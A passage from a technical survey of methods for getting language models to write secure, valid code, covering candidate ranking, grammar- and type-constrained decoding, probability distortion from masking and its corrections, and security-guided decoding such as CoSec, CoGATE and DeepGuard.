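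A judge that flags every program as insecure, as Llama 3.3 did in the test by Dai and colleagues, cannot help choose between them. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) recommends testing a judge with prompts designed to fool it, in addition to the usual check against known cases. The most relevant test for selection uses pairs of programs for the same task, one secure and one insecure.

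### Other ways to rank candidates

Training a model specifically to rank code by security also helps. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score each block of a program given the code before it. They used it to choose among 20 samples per CWEval task, without running functional tests first:

| Generating model | Selection method | Correct | Correct and secure |
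|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Highest probability | 56.8% | 32.7% |
| | General reward model | 57.1% | 38.7% |
| | SecCodePRM | 59.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Highest probability | 67.1% | 41.6% |
| | General reward model | 73.1% | 47.9% |
| | SecCodePRM | 78.2% | 54.6% |

About half of the larger model's 13-point gain came from picking working programs more often, while most of the smaller model's gain came from picking more secure ones. A general reward model with no security training achieved about half the gain for both models.

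On a second benchmark, with ten samples per prompt, SecCodePRM chose a secure program 85% of the time, compared with about 75% for random selection and 92% for a perfect picker. CodeQL was used both to judge security and to produce some of the training labels, so the ranker may partly have learned to predict CodeQL's alerts. The result also depended heavily on the rule for combining block scores, and one rule gave only 62%. Users would need to choose the rule on tasks separate from those they use to measure the result.

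Other large gains come from selectors that had access to the grading criteria. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) used CWEval's own security tests to choose among eight candidates on 25 CWEval tasks. They report that safety rose by as much as 28 points, from 66% to 94% for one model. But the selector returned nothing on 16% of the tasks for that model, and the scoring counts an empty answer as safe. If empty answers are not counted as safe, the 94% falls to 78%.

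In Ramesh and Huang's experiments, selection raised the joint score for correctness and security by only 1 to 12 points across four models, even though the selector had access to the tests. When they fitted the weights of the different checks to data, the test results got nearly all the weight, and the LLM judges got almost none or a negative weight. This is weak evidence about the value of judges in ordinary development, where nobody has the security tests in advance.

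Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, had several older models each write a program for every task, then filtered the programs with CodeQL. On one set of tasks, the secure share reached 79%, compared with 61% for the best single model. Because they also used CodeQL for grading, the 79% is the share of tasks for which at least one model wrote a program that CodeQL didn't flag. They ran no functional tests. Their methods that relied only on LLMs to find and fix flaws reached between 57% and 71%.

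### When every candidate is insecure

Ranking always puts one program first, even if all the candidates are insecure. In the 100-task example with the 74% picker, about 33 of the delivered programs would be insecure, and 30 of those would come from tasks where the model never wrote a secure version. The audit-pressure score can't be used to identify those tasks, because scores aren't comparable across tasks, so a low score doesn't show that a program is secure.

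Recognising when none of the programs is secure requires a check that can reject all of them, such as a security review by a person or a test that attacks each program. Model-written security tests can be as unreliable as model-written functional tests. In Al Mamun and Uddin's experiments, 291 repairs improved a program's results on model-written tests. The benchmark's own tests confirmed that 71 of these repairs made a program both correct and secure, but 11 left a previously correct and secure program incorrect, insecure or both. In five of those 11 cases, the model-written security test had rewarded unsafe behaviour. For example, one test expected ten bytes of content from a buffer that holds five.

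Before using a generated security test to select programs, a developer should validate it on both vulnerable and fixed code, as *A.S.E 2.0* did with its exploits. If every candidate fails a validated test, the developer should revise the prompt to name the weakness or try a stronger model, because more samples from the same prompt will probably repeat the flaw.

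## Restricting output to valid syntax and types

Constrained decoding works while the model is writing a program, whereas selection works on finished ones. It blocks every token that would make a valid program impossible. The output is guaranteed to parse, or to pass a type check, if the model finishes and the constrainer, the software that decides what to block, makes no mistakes. Two studies tested the same TypeScript constrainer on the same six models and reached opposite conclusions about whether it makes programs more likely to work.

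### Blocking tokens step by step

Suppose a model completing `find_user` has just written the secure version of the query:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?"
```

With invented probabilities, a constrainer for Python's grammar would have this effect:

| Next token | Model's probability | Can valid Python follow? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | 80% | yes | 89% |
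| `)` | 10% | yes | 11% |
| `]` | 6% | no | 0% |
| `:` | 4% | no | 0% |

Constrained decoding adds two steps to the ordinary loop, after the model has computed its probabilities and before the decoding procedure picks a token:

1. The constrainer works out which tokens could still lead to a valid program. It allows the end marker only if the text is already a complete valid program.
2. The decoding procedure sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and renormalises the rest, which means dividing them by their sum (0.9 here) so that they add up to 1 again.

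The syntax constraint allows the closing bracket because it is valid Python. The finished line would still fail when run because the query has a placeholder but no value to fill it.

Most of the difficulty is in step 1. If *L* is the set of valid programs, the constrainer must recognise the prefix language

$$L^p = \{\, s : ss' \in L \text{ for some } s' \,\}$$

which contains every text that some continuation would turn into a valid program. A function that decides whether a text belongs to this set is a completion engine. An ordinary parser or type checker can't serve as one, because it only decides whether a text is valid as it stands. It reports an error for both `cur.execute(` and `cur.execute(]`, although a closing bracket would complete `cur.execute(` and nothing can rescue `cur.execute(]`.

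Many grammar engines use masking, which means they check the whole vocabulary at each step and block all invalid tokens at once. An engine can instead draw one token, check only that token, and draw again if it is invalid. Both approaches give the same probabilities, because removing an invalid token leaves the ratios between the valid ones unchanged. Drawing first is much faster if each check is slow.

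### Fitting tokens to a grammar

Programming languages usually define their syntax with a context-free grammar, a set of rules such as "a call is a name followed by arguments in brackets". Before the rules are applied, a lexer groups characters into the grammar's basic symbols, such as names, numbers, brackets and quoted strings.

A model's tokens don't match these symbols one to one. The whole SQL query above is a single symbol in Python's grammar, but a model writes it in several tokens. A single token, such as `")`, can also both end a string and close a call.

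*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses a tiny language to show why it is difficult to determine which tokens are allowed. The answer depends on both how far the lexer has got within a word and which kind of word the grammar expects next. The language has two kinds of word, B (an *a* followed by one or more *b*'s) and C (an *a* followed by one or more *c*'s), and a text must alternate between them, starting with B. At the start, the token `aba` is valid because it makes one B and begins a word that can still become a C. After `ab`, the same token is invalid because it would produce two Bs in a row.

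GreatGramma prepares a table listing which sequences of symbols each token could produce from each state of the lexer. It uses this table to compute a mask in 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Earlier tools could take more than half an hour to prepare for a grammar, or more than a second per token.

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that misalignment between tokens and grammar symbols can significantly lower accuracy. Park and colleagues also found bugs in the engines. Some blocked valid tokens, and others kept an engine from ever finishing its preparation of simple grammars.

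### What a grammar costs and gains

Current engines add almost no delay for simple formats. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong et al., 2026) describes an engine that stores which tokens are always valid and which are never valid at each position in a grammar. During generation, it only has to check the few tokens whose validity depends on the earlier text. It also reuses stored results between grammars that share parts, which helps when each request brings a different set of JSON schemas. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for serving open-weight models, include the engine.

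Constraining output to a full programming language is harder. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, ran this engine on C++ and on Bython, a variant of Python that uses braces and semicolons instead of indentation. When the engine handled one request at a time, generation took up to twice as long for C++ and seven to nine times as long for Bython. In batches of eight, where every request waits for the slowest mask, two models took roughly 200 times as long on Bython and a third model exceeded the 24-hour limit.

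Sullivan and Koller removed most of this overhead by grouping tokens that the grammar treats alike. In C++, for instance, many pieces of variable names are grammatically interchangeable. Their tool, CFGzip, sorted one model's 128,256 tokens into about 3,100 groups, so the engine had to check only one token from each. Grouping does not change the output, and with it, generating Bython in batches of eight took only 1.3 to 3.1 times as long as unconstrained generation.

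The benefit depended heavily on how familiar the language was. The table gives the share of programs that passed their tests, without and with the grammar:

| Model | C++ | Bython |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% → 32.7% | 2.3% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% → 72.7% | 1.0% → 18.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.2% → 40.2% | 10.8% → 46.9% |

A company with its own configuration or query language may gain a lot from enforcing a grammar during decoding. The models already wrote C++ syntax well enough that enforcing it changed little. Some programs still failed to compile because the 500-token limit cut them off, and constrained decoding guarantees only that a truncated program could have been completed.

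### Adding types

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that about 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript written by six open-weight models were type errors, such as passing a number where a function expects text, rather than syntax errors. A context-free grammar can't in general express type rules, because they depend on what the program has declared earlier. The researchers therefore built a completion engine that tracks variables and their types.

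In their main example, the model has to write a function that decides whether a piece of text is an integer. It has converted the text to a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. TypeScript's `parseInt` expects text, so the expression is not yet acceptable. Five continuations show what each kind of constraint catches:

| Continuation | Problem | Grammar | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
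| `;` | leaves the bracket open | blocks | blocks |
| `ber` | turns `num` into the undeclared name `number` | allows | blocks |
| `()` | calls a number as if it were a function | allows | blocks |
| `, 10)` | passes a number instead of text | allows | blocks |
| `.toString()` | none | allows | allows |

CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` without the constraint and `.toString()` with it.

`num` has the wrong type, but later characters may change the type of the whole expression, so before rejecting it, the engine searches for a way to get from the current type to the required one. A number has a `.toString` function, and calling it returns text, so the engine allows `.toString`. It repeats this search whenever a partial expression could continue in several ways.

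Mündler and colleagues tested the method on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, compile errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have removed at most 9% and 5% of these errors. Functional correctness rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms for writing functions and translating them from Python. For writing functions, the absolute gain was 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points. For repairing programs that did not compile, the relative gain averaged 37%, from a much lower starting point.

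Constrained generation took about 40% to 50% longer in an unoptimised Python implementation that draws a token and then checks whether it is valid. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn was valid 99.4% of the time. Masking the whole vocabulary instead made every task exceed a five-minute limit.

### The study that found a loss

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same constrainer on the same six models. They ran each model ten times on HumanEval at each of three temperatures, and also ran the weakest and strongest models on MBPP. Programs written without the constraint passed their tests more often in every comparison, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant.

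The table shows functional correctness on HumanEval in both studies, without and with type constraints. The figures from Biagiola and colleagues are for a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Mündler and colleagues | Biagiola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% → 30.2% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% → 58.3% | 58.4% → 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% → 71.2% | 70.4% → 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% → 71.1% | 74.8% → 68.0% |
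| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% → 43.4% | 50.3% → 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% → 81.8% | 82.3% → 72.3% |

The results disagree mainly because the two studies applied the constraint differently. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without it, kept every program that compiled, and regenerated the rest under the constraint. They did this because their constrainer covers only part of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate what one covering the whole language would achieve.

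A program that doesn't compile also fails its tests, so replacing only those programs could raise the score but not lower it. The constrained method also got a second attempt that the baseline did not. Some of the replaced programs might have compiled on an unconstrained second attempt, but neither study compared constrained retries with unconstrained ones.

The results are compatible if the constraint helps with programs that would otherwise fail and harms some that would have worked. That favours generating code without the constraint first and turning this constrainer on only after the real compiler reports an error.

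### When the constrainer is wrong

A constrainer is incomplete if it blocks some valid programs, and unsound if it allows some invalid ones. A grammar alone is unsound for TypeScript because it accepts type errors. The type constrainer's main flaw is incompleteness. According to Biagiola and colleagues, it doesn't support user-defined types, imports, some type inference, or forward references (uses of a function defined later in the file).

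To measure how much this matters, they ran the constrainer over 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. It rejected 982 of them (23%), which means it would have blocked those valid programs during generation. Anyone considering a constrainer can run the same check on their own tasks.

One task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to *n*. Without the constraint, a model wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome` and defined that function below. With the constraint, the model could write `is` but not the rest of `isPalindrome`, because that function did not exist yet. It completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, so the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

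In other cases, the model never recovered and repeated the same text until it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. At a temperature of 0.1, 3.5% of Qwen2.5 32B's constrained HumanEval programs hit one of these limits, while none of its unconstrained programs did. Although the constraints were meant to guarantee valid types, they reduced the share of programs that compiled from 98.1% to 90.9%. Of the 10-point loss in correctness, 7.2 points correspond to additional programs that did not compile and 2.8 to additional ones that compiled but failed their tests.

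Biagiola and colleagues then took tasks on which the constrainer had rejected more than 90% of the model's programs, and used reinforcement learning to reward programs that it accepted. Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the tuned model achieved without constraints. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores nearly closed, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the final evaluation, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the constraint on during training, so the model learns from the outputs it produces under the grammar.

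The other remedy is a better constrainer. TOML, a configuration file format, is simple enough for a constrainer to cover its whole syntax. With a complete grammar, the share of Gemma 2 2B's files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B's share rose by one percentage point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, which almost never made syntax errors, did not improve.

When Biagiola and colleagues removed only the optional space before an equals sign from the complete grammar, the 80-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Most of its attempts timed out. A file with `port=80` means the same as one with `port = 80`, but the model had evidently learned to write the space. Forbidding comments or dotted names did no harm. The damage therefore depends on how often the model uses the forbidden feature, and omitting a rule that looks trivial can do the most damage.

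Biagiola and colleagues recommend prioritizing soundness to preserve the guarantee. For someone who can run the real compiler afterwards, prioritizing completeness seems better, because the compiler will catch an invalid program that the constrainer allowed but can't recover a valid one that it blocked.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Even a perfect constrainer can lead a model to the wrong program, because it checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not whether the model is likely to write one.

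Suppose a model can begin a program in two ways. It chooses branch A with a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of what it would write after A is valid. It chooses branch B with a probability of 0.1, and 90% of what it would write after B is valid. Both branches can lead to a valid program, so masking blocks neither and chooses A 90% of the time. Among the valid programs that the model would write freely, however, A's share is

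$$P(A \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 9\%$$

Masking makes A ten times too common, then forces the model into continuations to which it gave only a 1% probability. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking commits to a beginning even if the most probable texts with that beginning are errors. The palindrome program failed this way because the constrainer allowed `is`, which could have become the existing name `isNaN`, when the model was starting to write `isPalindrome`.

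To keep the model's own preferences among valid programs, the decoding procedure would have to choose token *t* after text *s* with a probability proportional to

$$p(t \mid s) \times V(s,t)$$

where *V* is the chance that the model, writing freely after *t*, would end up with a valid program. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this quantity expected future grammaticality when the constraint is a grammar. Masking in effect replaces *V* with 1 whenever it is above zero. Calculating *V* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for real code.

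Masking changes the output only when the constrainer blocks a token, so the distortion should be smaller for models that rarely make errors. But small error rates add up over a whole program. If blocked tokens were spread evenly, a model whose first draw for each token is valid 99.4% of the time would have at least one token blocked in 70% of 200-token programs. At 99.9%, the rate for Gemma 2 27B, this would happen in 18% of programs.

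### Correcting the distortion

The corrections aim to preserve the relative probabilities of valid programs. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes this aim for code: if the model is twice as likely to generate one valid program as another, that ratio should stay the same under the constraints. The more likely program may still be incorrect, but preserving the ratio avoids adding errors that come only from the masking.

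**Rejection sampling** achieves this exactly by generating whole programs without constraints and discarding the invalid ones. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of programs that are valid, or about ten in the example with branches A and B. For Qwen2.5 32B, whose unconstrained TypeScript programs compiled 98.1% of the time, it would take about 1.02 attempts if all tasks were equally hard. A user of a strong model can often get valid code this way with just a compiler, and the method also works on closed models.

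Generating whole outputs and rejecting the invalid ones takes many more model calls when valid outputs are rare. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a model that writes zeros and ones at random when only a string of zeros is valid. For 20 digits, rejecting whole strings takes about 21 million calls on average, while rejecting one digit at a time takes 40. They also prove that rejecting token by token doesn't in general preserve the model's probabilities, but many users don't mind this distortion because they need only one good program.

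**Grammar-aligned decoding** uses an algorithm called ASAp to estimate *V* from earlier samples. ASAp starts by treating every beginning as fully valid, as masking does. Each sample reveals blocked continuations, and ASAp subtracts their probability from the beginnings that led to them. In the example, suppose one pass through A reveals all the blocked 99%. A's weight drops from 0.9 to 0.009 while B's stays at 0.1, so the next sample chooses A about 8% of the time.

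ASAp needs many samples, however. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 14 small grammars for formulas. With 100 samples per grammar, ASAp came closer than plain masking to the model's true conditional probabilities on only three grammars, and took more than five times as long per sample. With a full SQL grammar, it needed about 84 minutes for a single sample.

Their own method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. They have the model write 1,000 texts without constraints and record which ones are valid. They then use these texts to train a very small predictor of *V*, which takes the next token and the current lexer and parser states as input. One version of SHIM matched or beat masking on 12 of the same 14 grammars and was slightly faster, probably because it avoided long forced completions. The study tested only four SQL queries, with mixed results,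 and measured closeness to the model's probabilities rather than correctness.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** develops several partial programs at once. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, the procedure has three repeating steps:

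1. Extend each partial program by one token, with masking.
2. Multiply its weight by the share of probability that the mask left unblocked.
3. From time to time, drop partial programs with low weights and copy those with high weights.

Suppose ten partial programs split as expected, nine into branch A and one into branch B. At the next token, the mask leaves 1% of the probability after A and 90% after B. The nine programs in A then have a combined weight of 0.09 and the one in B has a weight of 0.9, so A's share is 0.09/0.99, or 9%, which is correct. But with only ten programs, there is a 35% chance that none begins with B, and reweighting cannot then recover that branch.

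The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token, such as executing part of the code on a test case. Loula and colleagues tested the method on Python for data science, SQL and two other tasks. With it, small open-weight models outperformed models more than eight times their size. Removing the weight correction lowered accuracy, and methods whose output was closer to the target probabilities generally performed better. This is the best evidence that the distortion affects the quality of code as well as its probabilities.

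**Weighted rejection sampling** reduces the computation needed for step 2. Finding the unblocked share exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which was far too slow for the TypeScript type constrainer. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) presents a method that draws tokens until one is valid and calculates weights that still correct the distortion. This takes far fewer checks than masking, and fewer still with stronger models, because their first choice is more often valid.

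All of these methods except rejection sampling of whole programs need control of the decoding loop. All of them correct only the distortion from masking, so if a constrainer wrongly forbids forward references, even a perfect correction will only reproduce the model's preferences among programs without them.

### What valid code does for security

Both versions of `find_user` are valid Python, so a grammar constrainer allows both. It treats the query as a quoted string and doesn't interpret the SQL inside. Ordinary types don't help either, because the user's name and the query are both strings, and joining them produces another string. Code with a password written into the source or a missing permission check can also pass both syntax and type checks. So can C code that writes past the end of an array.

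Valid types prevent some errors that matter for security, such as calling a function that doesn't exist or confusing a number with text. A constraint can also raise secure-pass@1 indirectly by making more programs compile and work, if the same share of working programs is secure. Neither TypeScript study measured security, so whether that share stays the same is unknown.

An incomplete constrainer could introduce a flaw. Suppose a program should admit a user only `if (!isBlocked(userId))`, and defines `isBlocked` later in the file. If the constrainer rejects the forward reference and the model generates `isNaN` instead, the condition becomes `!isNaN(userId)`, which is true for every valid numeric ID. The program compiles but admits blocked users. This example is invented, but Biagiola and colleagues observed the same substitution. Poor support for imports carries a similar risk because it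 can block code that uses a well-tested library, leaving the model to write its own string handling.

A constrainer can rule out the injectable version of `find_user` only if it has a rule about where a query's text may come from. Neither Python's grammar nor its ordinary types include such a rule.

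## Steering token choice toward secure code

A person can write a security rule that Python's grammar lacks. For `find_user`, the rule might require the finished program to contain `?", (`, which ends a query with a placeholder and starts the list of values for it. The decoding procedure then searches for a likely program that contains this text. Alternatively, a second model trained on secure code can make the question mark more probable when the main model chooses its next token. Either method can produce a secure program that the main model would almost never write on its own, whereas selection can only pick from programs the model has already written.

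### Turning a weakness into required text

Fu and colleagues start from the CWE type that a task invites and express the usual defence as text that the program must or must not contain. A constraint can be a keyword, such as `escape` in code that puts a user's name on a web page. It can also be a template with gaps for the task's own variable names. For a C function that returns the array element at an index chosen by the user, the template is a bounds check such as

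```c
if (index >= 0 && index < size)
```

A forbidden phrase might be `shell=True`, which makes Python pass a command to the system shell, where an attacker can add further commands.

Code can contain the required text and still be insecure. A bounds check protects the array only if it comes before the read and tests the right variable. SVEN's broken deletion code, `cursor.execute("SELECT?", (email,))`, would satisfy the rule for `find_user`. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that token-level decoding cannot verify semantic properties. They suggest combining it with methods such as taint analysis, which traces untrusted input through a program.

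### Finding a likely program that contains the text

Masking is enough for a forbidden phrase, because the procedure can block whichever token would complete it. A required phrase is harder to enforce. At most steps the program could still include it later, so there is no token to block. Fu and colleagues' main method, Constrained Beam Sampling, develops many partial programs at once and repeats these steps:

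1. Extend each partial program with tokens sampled from the model, leaving out any that would complete a forbidden phrase.
2. Add further copies, extended with the token that starts or continues a required phrase, even if the model considers that token unlikely.
3. Group the partial programs by how much of the required text they contain.
4. Keep the most probable ones from each group.

The grouping matters because required text is often improbable. If the model gives a bounds check a probability of 1%, a partial program with the check scores about a hundred times lower than one without it, so ordinary beam sampling would soon drop the program with the check.

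Fu and colleagues also adapted MuCoLa, a gradient-based method for controlling text. It works on a draft of the whole program, represented as one vector per token, and repeatedly adjusts all the vectors to lower an energy of the form

$$E(y) = -\log P(y \mid x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i(y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* the draft. The first term is small when the model assigns the program a high probability. Each *c*ᵢ is a penalty for breaking one constraint, and λᵢ sets its weight. Every update moves the draft against the gradient and adds random noise, so different runs give different programs. The method finally converts the vectors back into tokens. A requirement near the end of the program can change an earlier line, which left-to-right decoding can't do. But each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so the method requires open weights and a lot of computation.

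### What the hand-written constraints achieved

On Fu and colleagues' 91 prompts, CodeGen's secure-pass@1 was 33.8% with unconstrained beam sampling and 51.25% with constrained decoding, a gain of about 17 points. SVEN's tuning added between two and three points, reaching 36.3% with unconstrained beam sampling.

Huang and colleagues later ran the method on newer models as a baseline for their own. They used 18 tasks from CodeGuard+, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues released:

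| Model | pass@1, plain → constrained | secure-pass@1, plain → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0% → 88.8% | 69.6% → 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.9% → 82.1% | 61.9% → 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 81.7% → 82.4% | 57.0% → 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.4% → 87.6% | 68.8% → 75.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.9% → 77.1% | 61.8% → 63.8% |

The constraints raised all five models' scores, with gains ranging from under 2 points to more than 19. With only 18 tasks, the outcome of one task can move a score by more than 5 points, so the small gains are weak evidence. On both DeepSeek models, the constraints beat every other method in the comparison, including Huang and colleagues' own. The constraints increased the time to generate 20 tokens by at most 39%.

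### When nobody has named the weakness

Fu and colleagues knew which weakness each prompt was meant to test when they wrote their constraints. A developer who asks for a page that displays a user's file isn't told which weakness to guard against. The code might let the user read files outside the intended folder, allow a script to run in the browser, or omit a permission check.

Some phrases, such as `shell=True`, can be forbidden in every program because few programs need them. Required phrases have to be chosen to suit each program, because otherwise the search would force an array bounds check into a function that builds a web page and has no use for one.

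A person or tool therefore has to predict the weakness first. If a predictor identified the weakness correctly for 70% of the prompts, and wrong constraints did no harm, CodeGen's score would be about 46% (0.7 × 51.25 + 0.3 × 33.8), which keeps most of the gain. The real figure would probably be lower, since requiring the wrong phrase can break a working program. Fu and colleagues' result is better read as showing what constraints can achieve once the weakness is known.

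Storhaug and colleagues used the model itself to predict vulnerable lines in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. They trained the model on code with labelled vulnerable lines, so that it learned to write a special label along with such a line. During decoding they blocked the label, which steered the model towards a different continuation. Their method needs labelled examples of each weakness, but no per-task constraints.

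### Letting a small security model propose tokens

*CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also relies on labelled examples, but uses them to train a separate, much smaller model. In this approach, called co-decoding, two models process the same text and jointly determine the next token. Filtering alone could not have solved every problem in the study because, in the null-pointer test for instance, CodeGen-350M never wrote a secure program.

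The security model is a tuned copy of the smallest model in the main model's family, because the two models must share a vocabulary. It is trained on 710 pairs of functions, each containing the code before and after a vulnerability was fixed. Training rewards the secure version on the tokens that the fix changed and keeps predictions close to the untuned model's on all other tokens.

CoSec doesn't average the two models' probabilities. Let *S*(*t*) be the security model's probability for token *t* and *B*(*t*) the main model's. At each step:

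1. Draw a token *t* from the security model.
2. Accept it if *B*(*t*)/*S*(*t*) is greater than a threshold *a*, normally 0.3.
3. Otherwise, discard it and draw a token from the main model.

If *A*(*t*) is 1 for tokens that pass the test and 0 for the rest, the combined probability is

$$P(t) = S(t)\,A(t) + R\,B(t), \qquad R = \sum_u S(u)\,\bigl(1 - A(u)\bigr)$$

where *R* is the chance that the procedure rejects the proposal. The main model's probabilities below are the ones from the `find_user` example at a temperature of 1, and the security model's are invented:

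| Token | Main model | Security model | Ratio | Accepted? | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'` | 53.2% | 5% | 10.6 | yes | 10.3% |
| `?` | 32.3% | 80% | 0.40 | yes | 83.2% |
| `%` | 11.9% | 5% | 2.4 | yes | 6.2% |
| `:` | 2.6% | 10% | 0.26 | no | 0.3% |

The share of programs that both work and resist injection rises from 35% to 83%. But CoSec loses its influence where the main model is most likely to write the insecure version. If the main model had given the question mark a probability of 20% instead of 32.3%, the ratio would be 0.25 and the procedure would reject the question mark. Its combined probability would then be 18%, slightly lower than without the guide.

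Li and colleagues report that CoSec raised the average security ratio of six models by 5% to 37%, while changes in functional correctness ranged from −8.5% to +97.9%. They measured security and correctness on different tasks, so these figures don't show how many programs were both secure and correct. Huang and colleagues measured both on the same programs and found that CoSec raised secure-pass@1 by 1 to 2 points on three models and lowered it by about 6.5 points on the other two.

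Temperature may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.1, which in the `find_user` example cuts the main model's probability for the question mark to 0.7% and raises the security model's to nearly 100%. The ratio is then below 0.01, so the procedure rejects the secure token every time.

Li and colleagues present CoSec as suitable for models available only through an API. To use it this way, the API would have to report the main model's probability for any token the security model proposes, then continue from that token if CoSec accepts it. The APIs for most of the strongest closed models of 2026 don't support this.

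### Ignoring the guide when it is unsure

CoSec's rule also has a weakness when the security model has no clear preference. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that *S*(*t*) is in the denominator of the ratio, so the security model's own proposal passes more easily when the model gives it less probability.

In the extreme case, the security model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each token then has a probability of 0.002%, and any token to which the main model gives more than 0.0006% passes the test. If 500 tokens pass, the procedure accepts a proposal 1% of the time, and the accepted token is a random pick from those 500. Twenty such steps in a program would give an 18% chance of at least one random token. The danger is greatest when both models spread their probability over many tokens, since a main model that concentrates it on a few leaves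 few tokens above the threshold.

CoGATE adds a check before the ratio test. If the security model's confidence is below a threshold τ, the procedure ignores it and draws from the main model. Hu and colleagues tried two measures of confidence. One is the probability of the security model's top token. The other is

$$c = 1 - \frac{H(S)}{\log V}$$

where *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the security model's probabilities and *V* is the vocabulary size. It is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all tokens are equally likely.

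A threshold of 0.6 is much stricter when applied to top-token probability than to entropy. The top-token threshold excludes the guide whenever no token reaches 60% probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the entropy threshold excludes the guide only when its predictions are at least as uncertain as a choice among 76 equally likely tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested whether confidence predicts useful guidance by changing the choice of a single token in partial programs by StarCoder-7B. They continued each program 25 times from the guided token and 25 times from the token StarCoder preferred. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, guidance made a secure and correct program less likely. It helped most at thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7, and above 0.9 the guide almost never intervened.

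They then tested six models on CWEval against CoSec+, a later version of CoSec with better training for the guide. The figures are for the entropy gate and show how often at least one of ten programs was both correct and secure:

| Model | No guide | CoSec+ | CoGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 27.5% | 30.8% | 33.1% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 34.6% | 36.8% | 44.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 27.9% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
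| StarCoder-7B | 29.6% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 30.2% | 33.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.0% | 44.2% | 56.8% |

These programs were generated at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.0, where the security model's probabilities are flatter, CoSec+ scored below the unguided model on three of the six, while CoGATE stayed above it on all six. This fits the explanation about noise and, together with the rejections at 0.1, suggests that ungated co-decoding works best at a moderate temperature.

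The gains for a single program are smaller. For the Qwen model, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 13.6% without a guide to 16.4% with CoSec+ and 19.8% with CoGATE. On the same benchmark, Al Mamun and Uddin measured 48.6% for a plain sample from a model of the same name and size. Hu and colleagues cut programs off at 256 tokens, which may explain some of the difference. A model that can finish its programs might gain less from the gate. Hu and colleagues also tuned τ on part of CWEval but left CoSec+ at its default threshold, which favours CoGATE. On HumanEval, the entropy gate lowered StarCoder-7B's pass@1 from 19.5% to 15.2%.

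### One bias for the whole program

Running a second model at every step is slow. DeepGuard, a method by Huang and colleagues, instead computes a single adjustment from the prompt and adds it to the logits throughout generation.

It first trains the main model on 803 pairs of vulnerable and secure programs, together with a small analyser that scores code from 0 (vulnerable) to 1 (secure). During training it also builds a table *T* with one score per token. A token's score goes up when the token appears in a secure program and down when it appears in a vulnerable one, within limits of −1 and 1. At generation time, the analyser reads the prompt once and gives it an average score *s*. The bias for token *t* and the new logit are

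$$b_t = (1-s)\,\frac{T_t}{\max|T|}, \qquad z'_t = z_t + b_t$$

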